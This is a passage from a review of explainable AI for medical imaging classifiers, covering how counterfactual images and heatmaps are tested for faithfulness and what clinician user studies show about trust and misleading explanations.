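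Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, recommended locating disease with a model built to detect or outline it. That solves the problem of location, but the second model's outline doesn't explain the original model's score.

More recent work tends to combine tests. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, a 2026 study of brain tumour scans, compared the share of each heatmap inside the tumour with the share expected by chance. It also removed and restored highlighted pixels to see whether the output depended on them, and randomized the model's weights. The paper warns that these measures are not evidence that the maps identify clinically meaningful structures.

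### Whether the answer changes, and by how small an edit

Counterfactual images allow a more direct test, because the tester can give the altered image to the classifier and see whether the prediction changes. The flip rate is the share of attempts that change it. A method with a low flip rate often fails to produce an explanation, but a high flip rate is weak evidence of a good explanation, because imperceptible noise can also change the prediction.

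In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) tested for such noise by checking whether each successful edit also worked on a copy of the classifier trained from different random weights. Bender and Morik later used the same test. In one experiment with photographs of faces, a diffusion method called DiME changed the classifier's answer in 88.5% of attempts, but only 12.4% of those edits also worked on the copy, or about 11 in every 100 attempts.

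An edit that passes this test probably uses something broader than a quirk of one set of weights. But the copy is a different model, and a classifier's quirks can matter too. For example, the developers of a hospital's classifier would want to know if a few faint pixels change its answer.

Researchers also measure the size of the edit, on the theory that a small edit shows only the necessary changes. But penalizing pixel differences can produce edits that people can't see. *Looking in the mirror* describes an attempt to use such a penalty during the development of Mirror-CFE. The generator learned to leave the image looking the same and add invisible noise that changed the classifier's answer. The paper replaces the penalty with one that makes distances between images follow distances between the classifier's internal features.

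Bender, Herrmann and colleagues prefer to count changed features. They use a separate network to score each image on a list of attributes (40 of them for faces, such as hair colour) and calculate the sparsity of an edit:

sparsity = 1 − average change in the other attributes / largest change

If an edit changes one attribute by 0.8 and three others by 0.1, 0.1 and 0, its sparsity is about 0.92. If it changes all four equally, its sparsity is 0. A high value means the edit mostly changes one listed attribute, but the measure is only reliable if the list includes every attribute that matters. If the list for a chest X-ray left out tubes, an edit that removed both a tube and an opacity (a white area in the lung) could get a perfect sparsity score.

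### The opacity and the chest tube

In an invented example, a classifier scores chest X-rays for fluid around the lungs and counts any score above 0.5 as positive. One patient's X-ray scores 0.82. It shows an opacity at the base of a lung and a chest tube for draining the fluid. A generator makes a counterfactual image without the opacity or the tube, and the score falls to 0.30.

The edit changes the classifier's answer and leaves the rest of the chest unchanged, so it does well on both previous tests. The tester then copies the two features back from the original, one at a time.

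| Version of the X-ray | Opacity | Tube | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | 0.82 |
| Counterfactual | No | No | 0.30 |
| Only the opacity restored | Yes | No | 0.33 |
| Only the tube restored | No | Yes | 0.66 |

Restoring the opacity raises the score by 0.03 and leaves the answer negative. Restoring the tube raises it by 0.36 and makes the answer positive. The two increases add up to 0.39, less than the full difference of 0.52, because each feature raises the score more when the other is present. Removing only the tube from the original lowers the score by 0.49, and removing only the opacity lowers it by 0.16. Averaging each feature's two effects attributes 0.425 of the 0.52 to the tube and 0.095 to the opacity.

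The tube therefore accounted for about four fifths of the change in the model's output. A doctor who saw only the original and the counterfactual image would probably attribute the change to the opacity, since fluid appears as an opacity on an X-ray.

The tester should also restore both features together. If the score returned to only 0.70, the generator must have changed something else that the classifier uses. The copied pieces also have to blend in, because a visible seam could change the score by itself. Swapping random patches of the same size, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their COVID-19 X-rays, helps rule this out. Even a careful test covers only the features that the tester thought to separate.

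### Planting a feature on purpose

With a real classifier, nobody knows the right explanation in advance. Researchers can instead build a shortcut into the training data and check whether the explanation shows it. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues pasted a copyright tag into the corner of face photographs so that the tag correlated with smiling. They also generated simple images of a square on a background. The classifier was supposed to judge the square's brightness, but it learned to use the background because the background usually matched the square's brightness and covered more of the image.

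For the squares, the researchers divided how often the edits changed the background by how often the classifier relied on it, so an ideal method would score about 1. Their own method, SCE, scored 1.04 and DiME scored 0. SCE also changed the classifier's answer every time, while DiME did so in 31.9% of attempts. When the researchers removed the generator from SCE, the share of successful edits that also worked on a copy of the classifier fell from 96% to 41%. The generator can invent features, as the previous section explained, but here it also kept out much of the noise.

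A method that finds a planted tag may still miss a chest tube, because the tag is easy to see and always in the same place, and the researchers know to look for it. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that heatmaps can miss shortcuts based on an image's scale or colours, or on the absence of a feature. For example, hospitals use different scanners and stains for tissue slides, and when the resulting colour difference covers the whole slide, a heatmap has no particular place to highlight.

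### Fidelity, understandability and sufficiency

These tests can disagree, so a method's ranking depends on which ones its developers choose. In a 2025 paper, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues argued that the field had concentrated too much on realistic images and small edits. They proposed three broader criteria, taken from a 1993 paper by Swartout and Moore on explaining expert systems.

*Fidelity* means that the edit follows the classifier's main behaviour. The paper measured it with the copied classifier and, where two features competed, by checking whether the edits changed the dominant one. *Understandability* means that a person can take in the change, which the paper measured by sparsity. *Sufficiency* means that the explanation contains enough information to act on. To test this, the paper compared two counterfactual images of each original and measured how different the edits were.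 SCE encourages variety by preventing the second edit from repeating the first. On a classifier for blond hair, it produced one image with darker hair and another with changes to male or female features, which revealed a shortcut that a single image could have missed.

The researchers also tested whether the images helped to repair the classifier. A simulated user with access to a more reliable model identified edited images in which the classifier's answer had changed but the true class had not. They added these images to the training data with the correct label, retrained the classifier and calculated the share of its errors that disappeared.

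The only medical test used tissue slides, with cancer samples from one hospital and healthy samples from another. All figures are percentages, and a negative number in the last column means that retraining added errors.

| Method | Answers changed | Of those, also changed the copy's answer | Sparsity | Variety | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 56.5 | 29.2 | 55.0 | 18.6 | 7.0 |
| DiME | 93.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 8.3 | −3.8 |
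| FastDiME | 77.5 | 60.0 | 55.2 | 8.2 | 16.3 |
| SCE | 53.0 | 100.0 | 58.0 | 33.6 | 22.0 |

SCE was the most useful method for repairing the classifier, although it changed the fewest answers. DiME changed the most answers and was the least useful, so a comparison based on flip rates alone would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

SCE came first on the copied-classifier test in five of six combinations of data and classifier. It probably had an advantage, because it searches for edits using a smoothed copy of the classifier and the test uses another copy. The same team also designed both the method and the tests, which is another reason to discount its lead somewhat. The simulated user already had reliable answers, so the results don't show that a pathologist would notice the hospital shortcut from the same pictures.

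### Tests for false structures in scans

Medical imaging has a related problem. To shorten a scan or reduce the radiation dose, a scanner can collect less data and let a neural network fill in the rest, but the network sometimes adds anatomy that isn't there. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) proposed maps that separate errors in what the scanner measured from errors in what the software filled in. Making these maps requires a mathematical description of the scanner, which developers don't always have.

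Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have since developed a test that needs only a reference image from a complete scan. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, divide both images into small patches and compare each pair at every level of detail, from coarse shapes to fine edges:

FRC(r) = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² · Σ|F₂|²)

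F₁ and F₂ are the two patches broken down into spatial frequencies, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and the sums cover all frequencies at detail level r. The result is close to 1 where the patches match, and it always drops at the finest levels, where noise dominates. The test flags the patch if the result drops at a coarser level than a set limit. The researchers set the limit for CT scans using false structures they had marked in five images.

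They tried it on a network that sharpened CT scans that had a quarter of the normal resolution. The test flagged 3.7% of 12,032 patches when the scans resembled the network's training data and 6.5% when the scans had been processed differently. In one case, the network had made fat look like air, and radiologists are trained to look for air in places where it shouldn't be. A newer network got better scores on standard measures of whole-image quality, but the test flagged more of its patches. Some of these could be false alarms. The test also missed some false structures, although it often caught them in neighbouring slices of the same scan.

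Whole-image scores have the same weakness when applied to counterfactual images. A false 10-by-10-pixel nodule covers 0.2% of a 224-by-224-pixel X-ray, so it would hardly affect an average measure of how close the altered image is to the original.

The test only partly applies here because it needs a reference. In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, another paper by FDA scientists, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) define a hallucination as a plausible error and warn that people may be unable to find every one without a reference image. Latent Shift has a reference at one stage, because its autoencoder first redraws the patient's X-ray without any edit. Comparing the redrawn X-ray with the original patch by patch could show what the autoencoder lost or added. The original is also a reference for any area that an edit was supposed to leave alone.

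Inside the edited area, the test would flag the intended change along with any mistake. It has no reference image, because nobody has an X-ray of the same patient at the same moment without the disease. Written explanations are easier to check because the image they describe is the reference. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) describes MedHallBench, a benchmark that checks whether generated radiology reports contain findings absent from the image.

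All of these tests compare a picture or a report with the patient, without checking how the classifier reached its result. In the hypothetical example, the classifier relied mostly on the tube, but an explanation that highlighted the opacity would pass any test for false structures because the opacity was real.

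## Studies in which clinicians were shown generated counterfactual images

Computer tests can measure how closely a counterfactual image follows the classifier, but not what a clinician will conclude from it. In most studies with people, researchers have asked experts whether generated images look real or which features have changed. Only a few studies have measured confidence or trust, which are more relevant to whether a misleading image leads to a wrong decision.

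### Ophthalmologists grading generated eyes

Diabetic retinopathy damages the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, and doctors screen for it with photographs of the retina. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adds signs of the disease to a photograph of a healthy eye or removes them from a photograph of a diseased one. The system generates the edited image with a diffusion model guided by a classifier.

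The researchers first tested whether experts could recognize the generated photographs. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers looked at three photographs at a time, two real and one generated, and tried to pick out the generated one. The photographs disappeared after 20 seconds. Participants were right 36.3% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. An older method, which alters the photograph without a diffusion model, left wavy patterns and artificial-looking lines. The ophthalmologists picked out its images 90.4% of the time.

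Five ophthalmologists graded 40 photographs, half of them generated, for retinopathy serious enough to need a referral. They graded 81% of the real photographs correctly and 78% of the generated ones (p = 0.6). For a generated photograph, the correct answer was the diagnosis the software was meant to depict. Ilanchezian and colleagues reasoned that the ophthalmologists would have done worse on the generated photographs if the software's changes had no clinical meaning.

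Each percentage comes from only 100 gradings, so a p-value of 0.6 does not show that accuracy was equal on real and generated photographs. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.41 to 1.65. If accuracy on real photographs is 81%, that means accuracy on generated ones could be anywhere from about 64% to 88%. The researchers had also selected generated photographs that looked especially real, each of which more than five participants in the first study had mistaken for a real one. The real photographs had an advantage too, because only they included a few severe cases, which are easier to recognize.

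The system was less convincing on optical coherence tomography, a type of scan that shows the retina in cross-section. Ophthalmologists picked out generated scans in every category more often than chance, and picked out those meant to look normal 66.7% of the time. The software had filled the cavities left by disease without restoring the retina's normal thickness. It also drew the bumps typical of another eye disease as unnaturally regular waves.

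### What realism leaves out

Ten of the 20 generated photographs in the grading study came from healthy eyes. When an ophthalmologist graded one of these as retinopathy, the study counted the answer as correct. That makes sense for teaching images, one of the uses the researchers propose, but in a clinic the same answer would diagnose a disease the patient doesn't have. The 78% therefore also measures how readily experts accept generated signs of disease, or their removal, as real.

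Ilanchezian and colleagues write that their images "faithfully introduce meaningful features of each class", but this is faithfulness to the disease. The ophthalmologists had no way to judge whether those features influenced the classifier.

The two can differ because of how the researchers made the lesions visible. When they steered the diffusion model with their ordinary classifier, the lesions added to healthy eyes were hardly noticeable, so they also used a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial noise, whose gradients produce more recognizable features. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on healthy and diseased eyes) was 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifier. To limit the second classifier's influence, the researchers kept the combined direction of the edit within a set angle of the ordinary classifier's gradient. The final pictures still depend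 partly on the second classifier, which the researchers were not trying to explain.

The amount of disease shown also depended on a setting that controls how close the edited photograph must stay to the original. Even at a strict setting, about 96% of the edited photographs of healthy eyes changed the classifier's answer. Looser settings added more lesions and made them sharper, and the loosest also altered the blood vessels. The researchers chose a value in between, partly by how the images looked. A doctor who counted the lesions to estimate how much disease it takes to change the classifier's answer would mostly be measuring the effect of this setting.

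Greater realism can also make generated changes harder to notice. A doctor can tell from an artificial-looking line across the retina that software has altered the image, but not from a convincing haemorrhage in the wrong place. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, radiologists reviewing single images rarely detected the synthetic ones. The paper concludes that human inspection alone is unlikely to be an adequate safeguard. It also warns that someone could alter their own normal X-ray to show disease, for instance to support an insurance claim.

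Less experienced readers did somewhat better with a different generator. Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, recruited 26 medical students and 16 doctors online. The images were for teaching, not for explaining a classifier's answer. Participants answered by moving a slider between two options and scored up to 100 points, with more points the closer they came to the correct end. When they saw a real X-ray beside an altered version from the same patient, they averaged 67.4 points for identifying the real one. With single images, they averaged 63.7.

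When the real X-ray showed fluid around the lungs and the altered one showed pneumonia, more confident participants tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.50). Participants also diagnosed generated X-rays less accurately than real ones, unlike the ophthalmologists in the retinal study. Generator quality or the retinal study's selection of especially realistic photographs could explain this difference.

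In a final task, Mohr and colleagues asked participants to choose follow-up steps, such as blood tests or medication, and then revealed whether the X-ray was real. Participants changed more of their choices after learning that an image was generated than after learning that it was real, although they were no more likely to change at least one. The task was exploratory and didn't assess whether the choices were good, but it suggests that an unlabelled generated image can influence a treatment plan.

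### Pathologists and radiologists naming the changes

Experts can also describe how the original and altered images differ, which gives researchers specific claims to check. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* with MoPaDi, a system that alters small square images of tissue taken from microscope slides. One of their classifiers was designed to detect microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, in bowel cancer.

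Three pathologists viewed 52 series of images for this classifier. Each series began with an image of the original tissue and altered it step by step until it resembled the opposite class. The pathologists used a prepared checklist to record the features they saw in the first and last images. As the images changed towards microsatellite instability, glands disappeared, the cells grew in more solid sheets and there was more mucus. Earlier research had linked all these changes to the condition.

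This suggests that the classifier had learned the right features, but its AUC was only 0.73 in cross-validation and 0.67 on frozen tissue from another collection. The classifier may have used the textbook features badly, or the generator may have drawn some of them because they usually accompany the features the classifier did use. Žigutytė and colleagues treat the pictures as hypotheses about the model, not findings about the disease. They counted a feature as present if any of the three pathologists ticked it, which makes features look more common than they would to a typical pathologist.

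Many of the altered squares had also changed colour, probably because hospitals stain their slides differently. To measure the effect of colour, the researchers made hybrid images that combined the original's structure with the altered version's colours, and the reverse. They scored the hybrids and averaged the effects, much as in the previous section's example of the opacity and the chest tube. Edits towards instability raised the classifier's raw score by a median of 8.9 points. Structure contributed a median of 7.4 points and colour a median of 1.1.

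A pathologist could not have worked out these proportions from the pictures alone. The software may not separate colour from structure cleanly, though, and "structure" still includes glands, mucus and everything else with a shape. Three other classifiers, trained separately on features from different models, also responded to the edits in the intended direction, so the edits are less likely to have been adversarial noise. This doesn't show which visible feature was responsible.

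MoPaDi's classifiers use features extracted by the generator's encoder, so they represent tissue in the same way as the generator. A hospital's existing classifier would lack this advantage.

Some of the less convincing images were informative. In one task, the researchers altered image tiles of squamous cell lung cancer until the classifier labeled them adenocarcinoma, another lung cancer. Some of the altered tiles still had squamous features that would be unusual in adenocarcinoma. The researchers suggest that the classifier may have relied on other features. A generator that changed every feature to match the new label would have produced a more convincing image but hidden this discrepancy.

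Four raters also tried to tell 150 real squares from 150 generated ones and judged 41.7% of the generated squares to be real. When in doubt, they tended to answer "real". Mistaking a generated square for a real one is the riskier error when the question is whether a feature belongs to the patient.

*CheXplaining in Style* (Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues, 2022) used StyleGAN, a type of generative adversarial network, to explain classifiers for an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and partial lung collapse. The method finds the main ways in which the generator's images vary and selects those that change the classifier's score the most. Radiologists first listed the signs they would expect for each disease. The researchers then altered 10 healthy X-rays in each of the three most influential ways, and the radiologists found that most of the main signs had appeared.

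In one published example, an X-ray edited towards an enlarged heart also gained a pacemaker, which the patient did not have. Atad and colleagues took this to show that the classifier had learned to associate pacemakers with heart disease. They may be right, since a pacemaker is a useful clue. But the generator could have learned to draw wide hearts and pacemakers together, like the pneumothorax and chest tube in the earlier example. The researchers report no test in which they added only the pacemaker and scored the result. The radiologists could confirm that the image contained a pacemaker, but not that it affected the classifier's score.

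### An audit of five skin-cancer classifiers

Three of the researchers who had exposed the shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers took more precautions in a later project on skin cancer. In the 2023 preprint *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers, including two from smartphone apps. They adapted Progressive Exaggeration, a method in which a generator learns to push a classifier's score up or down. Singla and colleagues had developed the method and later applied it to medical images.

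DeGrave and colleagues found that the original version could also alter features that didn't affect the classifier's answer. They changed the training so that the generator would alter a feature only if that changed the score as intended. The generator also made two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant, and the dermatologists compared the two. If the generator changes every photograph in the same way when redrawing it, the change appears in both versions and can't be mistaken for an explanation.

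Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of paired images in a blinded review, in random order. The researchers had already removed pairs that failed to produce the intended answers or contained visible artefacts. For each pair, the dermatologists decided which version looked more like melanoma and recorded the differences.

The most frequent difference was a darker lesion, which most of the classifiers treated as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. But the classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin, including its hair, brown spots and texture. For one classifier, modelled on a competition winner, the surrounding skin differed in pinkness in 42% of the pairs made from dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. The researchers attributed this difference to lighting or camera settings.

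They then tested the effect of pinkness without a generator by shifting the colours of 20,260 real images and scoring them again. As the pairs had suggested, pinker images scored as more benign on a classifier called DeepDerm and more malignant on Scanoma, one of the smartphone apps. DeepDerm's average score fell by as much as 0.17. This is much stronger evidence than the dermatologists' notes alone, because it doesn't depend on anything the generator drew.

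DeGrave and colleagues could run this check only for colour, because no existing tool could reliably add or remove a feature such as an irregular pigment network without changing others. For features other than colour, the conclusions depend on whether the revised training prevented irrelevant edits. The number of pairs in which a feature changed also doesn't measure its importance. The count partly reflects what the generator tends to draw and what dermatologists notice, and a change that is hard to see can have a large effect on the score.

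The audit also found that Scanoma agreed most with the dermatologists about which version of a lesion looked more malignant, although other classifiers were better at identifying melanoma. A doctor choosing a classifier by how sensible its counterfactual images looked might have picked Scanoma over a better one. At the other extreme, ModelDerm tended to disagree with the dermatologists on dermoscopic images and treated darker lesions as more benign. Its developers had never trained it on dermoscopic images, so in this case the strange counterfactuals revealed a real weakness.

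The dermatologists had no patient to treat and were looking for consistent patterns across many images, which helps to average out an occasional invented feature. A doctor who sees one counterfactual image of one lesion doesn't have that protection.

### Confidence in right and wrong predictions

The study of Latent Shift, the method that produces looping X-ray videos, resembled clinical use more closely. Cohen and colleagues asked two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, to review 240 positive predictions covering six findings. Half of the predictions were false positives. The radiologists saw each prediction once with three gradient heatmaps and once with the video and a heatmap made from it, and each time rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

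A good explanation should raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in false ones. Confidence in correct predictions was 0.15 points higher with the video than with the gradient heatmaps (p = 0.01). Confidence in false positives was 0.04 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.57). Cohen and colleagues had expected lower confidence in false positives, and they wrote that the results "raise concerns in overconfidence". They added that some of the false positives might have been correct predictions, because the labels in the X-ray collection could be wrong.

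Although only one of the two increases in confidence was statistically significant, the study doesn't show that the video helped selectively, because the increases don't differ reliably from each other. Each group had 240 pairs of ratings, and the individual changes varied widely, with standard deviations of about 1 point. If the ratings were independent, the difference of 0.11 points between the increases would have a standard error of about 0.09, so it could easily be due to chance. By the same rough calculation, the true change for false positives could be anywhere from −0.09 to +0.17 points. The study therefore shows neither that the video made the radiologists overconfident nor that it left their confidence in false positives unchanged.

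Results for individual findings were more mixed. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* reports the same ratings, so it does not count as a second study, but it identifies two findings for which the video seemed most useful.

| Finding | Change in confidence, correct predictions | Change in confidence, false positives |
|---|---|---|
| All six findings | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Mass | +0.25 | −0.15 |
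| Partial lung collapse | +0.23 | −0.03 |

The result for masses is what a good explanation should achieve, and the shrinking port described earlier is a plausible reason for it. But each finding had only 20 correct and 20 false predictions, and these were the two best results out of six. No one could rely on the difference until a new study tested masses specifically.

The radiologists also rated whether the classifier was looking at the correct feature. They tended to give higher ratings when the heatmap overlapped more with an expert's outline of the disease. This suggests they were judging whether the explanation made medical sense rather than whether it was faithful to the classifier.

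The radiologists' written comments show how hard it is to recognize an unfaithful explanation. One radiologist found the video more intuitive and said it increased confidence that the model was using the right feature for most findings. The same radiologist noticed that the model often seemed to respond to the edge of an abnormality, or even to the opposite lung, and wondered whether it had a different "interpretation" style. That is possible, but the autoencoder may also have changed the opposite lung for reasons unrelated to the model's prediction. Cohen and colleagues did not compare faithful videos with unfaithful ones, so the ratings can't show which explanation is correct.

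The radiologists never saw a prediction without an explanation, so the study can't show whether the videos and heatmaps both raised confidence in false positives. It also measured confidence rather than diagnoses, so it can't show whether any explanation would have changed a radiologist's report. One of the two radiologists has the same initials as a co-author, Evan Zucker. If they are the same person, he may have favoured the new method more than an outsider would.

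### Trust among people without medical training

Mertes and colleagues ran a larger experiment with their *GANterfactual* method, but only eight of the 118 people in the final analysis had experience in healthcare. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heatmap, LIME or LRP, for the same pneumonia classifier.

For each of 12 chest X-rays, participants gave their own diagnosis, used the explanation to predict the AI's answer, and then learned what the AI had answered. The researchers asked for both judgements because people in a pilot study had tended to assume that the AI reasoned as they did. Afterwards, participants described what they thought the AI paid attention to and rated their satisfaction, trust and emotions. The counterfactual group did significantly better on these ratings and on understanding the AI.

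The prediction task may have given the counterfactual images an advantage. The classifier could give only two answers, and the altered image was designed to show the opposite of its answer. If the lungs became clearer as the participant moved a slider from the original to the altered image, the classifier had almost certainly answered "pneumonia", and if they became cloudier, "not pneumonia". A participant could therefore predict the answer without learning which features the classifier used, or whether the generator had added others. The heatmaps marked important areas but gave no such clue about the answer.

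The higher trust is also not clearly a benefit. The classifier was right on about 92% of its test images, but the researchers chose six correct and six incorrect answers for the experiment. Participants saw the AI's answers but were not told whether they were correct. The counterfactual images therefore increased trust in an AI that was wrong half the time, among people who could not easily tell. The study did not ask participants to accept or reject the AI's advice, so it did not measure overreliance.

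In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (2023), Min Hun Lee and Chong Jun Chew asked seven therapists and ten laypeople to assess stroke survivors' movements with help from an AI. Both groups relied too much on the AI's wrong answers, but counterfactual explanations reduced this overreliance by 21% compared with explanations that highlighted the most important features. This suggests that counterfactuals don't always make people more credulous. However, the explanations were not generated medical images, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a generator draws a convincing sign of disease that isn't there.

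### The missing experiment

None of the studies reviewed here randomly assigned experts to see faithful counterfactual images or ones with hallucinated features and then compared their decisions. The retinal study compared real photographs with generated ones, and the Latent Shift study compared a video against heatmaps. Neither measured any hallucinated features in its material. There is good evidence that experts can mistake generated images for real ones, and some evidence that generators draw features the classifier didn't need, but no direct measurement of how often such features lead a clinician to a wrong diagnosis.

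Mertes and colleagues had most of what they needed to run a version of this experiment with laypeople. They had trained two generators, one tied to the classifier and one that did not use it. Showing each generator's images to a different group would have tested whether people notice when an image has little to do with the classifier. Their user study used only the first generator and compared its images with heatmaps.

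Žigutytė and colleagues want to test whether MoPaDi makes expert review more efficient than heatmaps do, and Kelly and colleagues plan to study whether clinicians find the group's patches useful for auditing a model. Neither proposed study includes deliberately misleading counterfactual images.

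## Experiments with wrong or misleading heatmaps and written reasons

Researchers have tested wrong explanations more directly with heatmaps and written reasons than with counterfactual images. In these experiments, a wrong answer from the AI can mislead a clinician by itself, and the explanation can then reduce or increase the harm. These effects are easy to confuse, so researchers have to compare wrong advice against no AI to measure the first, and the same wrong advice with and without its explanation to measure the second. Few experiments include both comparisons.

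### Eighty X-rays and one classifier in four versions

The most detailed experiment is the 2024 study by Kayser and colleagues, who recruited 85 doctors and medical students with some training in reading chest X-rays. They wanted people who knew enough to disagree with an AI but might still want its help, rather than specialist radiologists.

Each participant read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions. They always saw the AI's advice, which named a single finding, such as pneumonia, and some information about the patient. Depending on the condition, they also saw a heatmap, a written reason, both, or neither. They then marked the finding as "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present".

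The researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI, so that opinions of the AI would not carry over from one condition to the next. In fact, the same classifier gave all the advice. The order of the conditions was random, participants had to take three-minute breaks, and the best-scoring 20% received double pay.

Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps, and a language model attached to the classifier wrote the reasons. The language model was trained on sentences linking findings to their evidence in real radiology reports, and it wrote each reason to fit the answer the classifier had already given.

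Three radiologists reviewed 160 cases, judging whether the advice was right and scoring the explanations for correctness. The researchers chose 80 of these cases so that the AI was right 70% of the time and the correctness scores were spread as evenly as possible. The experiment therefore included many good explanations for wrong answers and bad explanations for right ones, so the study's averages do not estimate what would happen in a hospital, where those combinations may be less common.

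### Four combinations of advice and explanation

Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the median correctness score and gave each combination a name.

| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI's advice is wrong | Revealing | Misleading |
| AI's advice is right | Confusing | Convincing |

A revealing explanation is so poor that it exposes the AI's mistake. In one of the paper's examples, the AI wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and the poorly rated explanations helped participants notice the error. A confusing explanation makes correct advice seem wrong. In another example, the AI correctly identified aspiration (food or fluid breathed into the lungs), but participants did worse with the explanations than without them.

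Misleading explanations are less intuitive because their content is mostly true. Suppose an X-ray shows a cloudy patch caused by an infection, and the AI says that the lung is bleeding. A heatmap could correctly highlight the patch and a sentence could accurately describe it, but both would make the wrong diagnosis easier to believe.

The paper calls revealing and convincing explanations "insightful", and confusing and misleading ones "deceptive". It reports differences in accuracy predicted by a statistical model that accounts for participants' skill and the difficulty of the images. These differences are written with a percent sign but appear to be percentage points.

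Deceptive heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation (p < 0.05). Deceptive combinations of a heatmap and a written reason lowered it by 3.9 points (p = 0.06). Insightful combinations raised accuracy compared with no explanation, but the paper gives the gain as 4.3 points in one place and 6.3 in another.

Written reasons on their own were an exception to this pattern, because participants tended to agree with them whatever they contained. Participants accepted the AI's advice 67.3% of the time when it came with only a written reason, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy was 6.2 points lower with written reasons than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points lower than with both together. Misleading written reasons did the most harm, making participants 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than they were with no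 explanation.

When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, accuracy was 6.6 points higher with written reasons than with heatmaps, because participants who saw a bad heatmap were more inclined to reject the good advice.

Across all 80 X-rays, the four conditions did not differ significantly. This would be expected if gains and losses offset each other. An accuracy gain of about 2.7 points on the 70% of cases without wrong advice would cancel, in the average, a loss of 6.2 points on the other 30%.

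Participants did not notice the problem with written reasons. On average, they ranked the AI that gave written reasons highest and the one that showed heatmaps lowest. They also thought the heatmap version was 17% less accurate, although both used the same classifier. They spent the most time on X-rays with written reasons, averaging 42.8 seconds each, compared with 39.6 seconds with a heatmap and 36.0 seconds with no explanation.

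Some of these figures are less certain than others. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which limits how far they could pick out favourable results, but they compared many pairs of conditions. The comparison with "no explanation" is also approximate, because those cases had no explanation to score. The researchers sorted them by the average score that explanations of the same X-rays received in the other conditions.

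### Correct for the patient, unknown for the classifier

The radiologists had no information about what the classifier had used, so their scores measured explanation correctness and not faithfulness.

This affects how to read the four categories. If a classifier detected a pneumothorax from the chest tube, as in the earlier example, radiologists would probably give a faithful heatmap over the tube a low score. If the patient did have a pneumothorax, the heatmap would count as "confusing" and therefore "deceptive", even though it accurately showed that the classifier relied on the tube. A heatmap that didn't reflect how the classifier works but happened to cover the pocket of air would count as "convincing".

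The same doubt applies more strongly to written reasons. The language model learned to write what a radiologist might have written about a given finding, and its training did not reward describing the classifier's behaviour accurately.

The study therefore can't show whether a more faithful explanation would have helped the participants. It also had no condition without AI advice, so it measures how explanations changed the effect of wrong advice, but not how much harm the wrong advice did by itself.

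### Heatmaps that exposed a biased classifier

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, using a classifier they had deliberately made faulty. The 457 participants, whose median age was 34, were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states.

Each clinician received descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Because pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) can occur together, clinicians judged separately how likely each disease was to be a cause for each patient.

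The clinicians received no AI advice for the first two patients, which provided a baseline. They received AI advice for the next six, from a standard model for three and a deliberately biased one for the other three. For the last patient, they received advice from an imaginary colleague, The Hospitalist reports. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the AI's predictions and 226 to see heatmaps as well.

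Each clinician saw a model with one of three biases, described in the trial's registry entry, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*. One model always rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. Another always rated heart failure as likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third always rated COPD as likely when the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter. In each case, the scores for the other two diseases came from the standard model. According to a copy of the entry on Syfrah, scores ran from 0 to 100, and a Grad-CAM heatmap appeared only when a score was above 50.

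The researchers had created the biases themselves, so they had a good idea of what a faithful heatmap should look like. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they created the pneumonia bias by training a model to predict age and presenting its output as a prediction of pneumonia. In one example, the heatmap marked the patient's bones, whose density is a clue to age, instead of the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

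The clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements without AI. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| AI model and what clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, prediction only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard, prediction and heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased, prediction and heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

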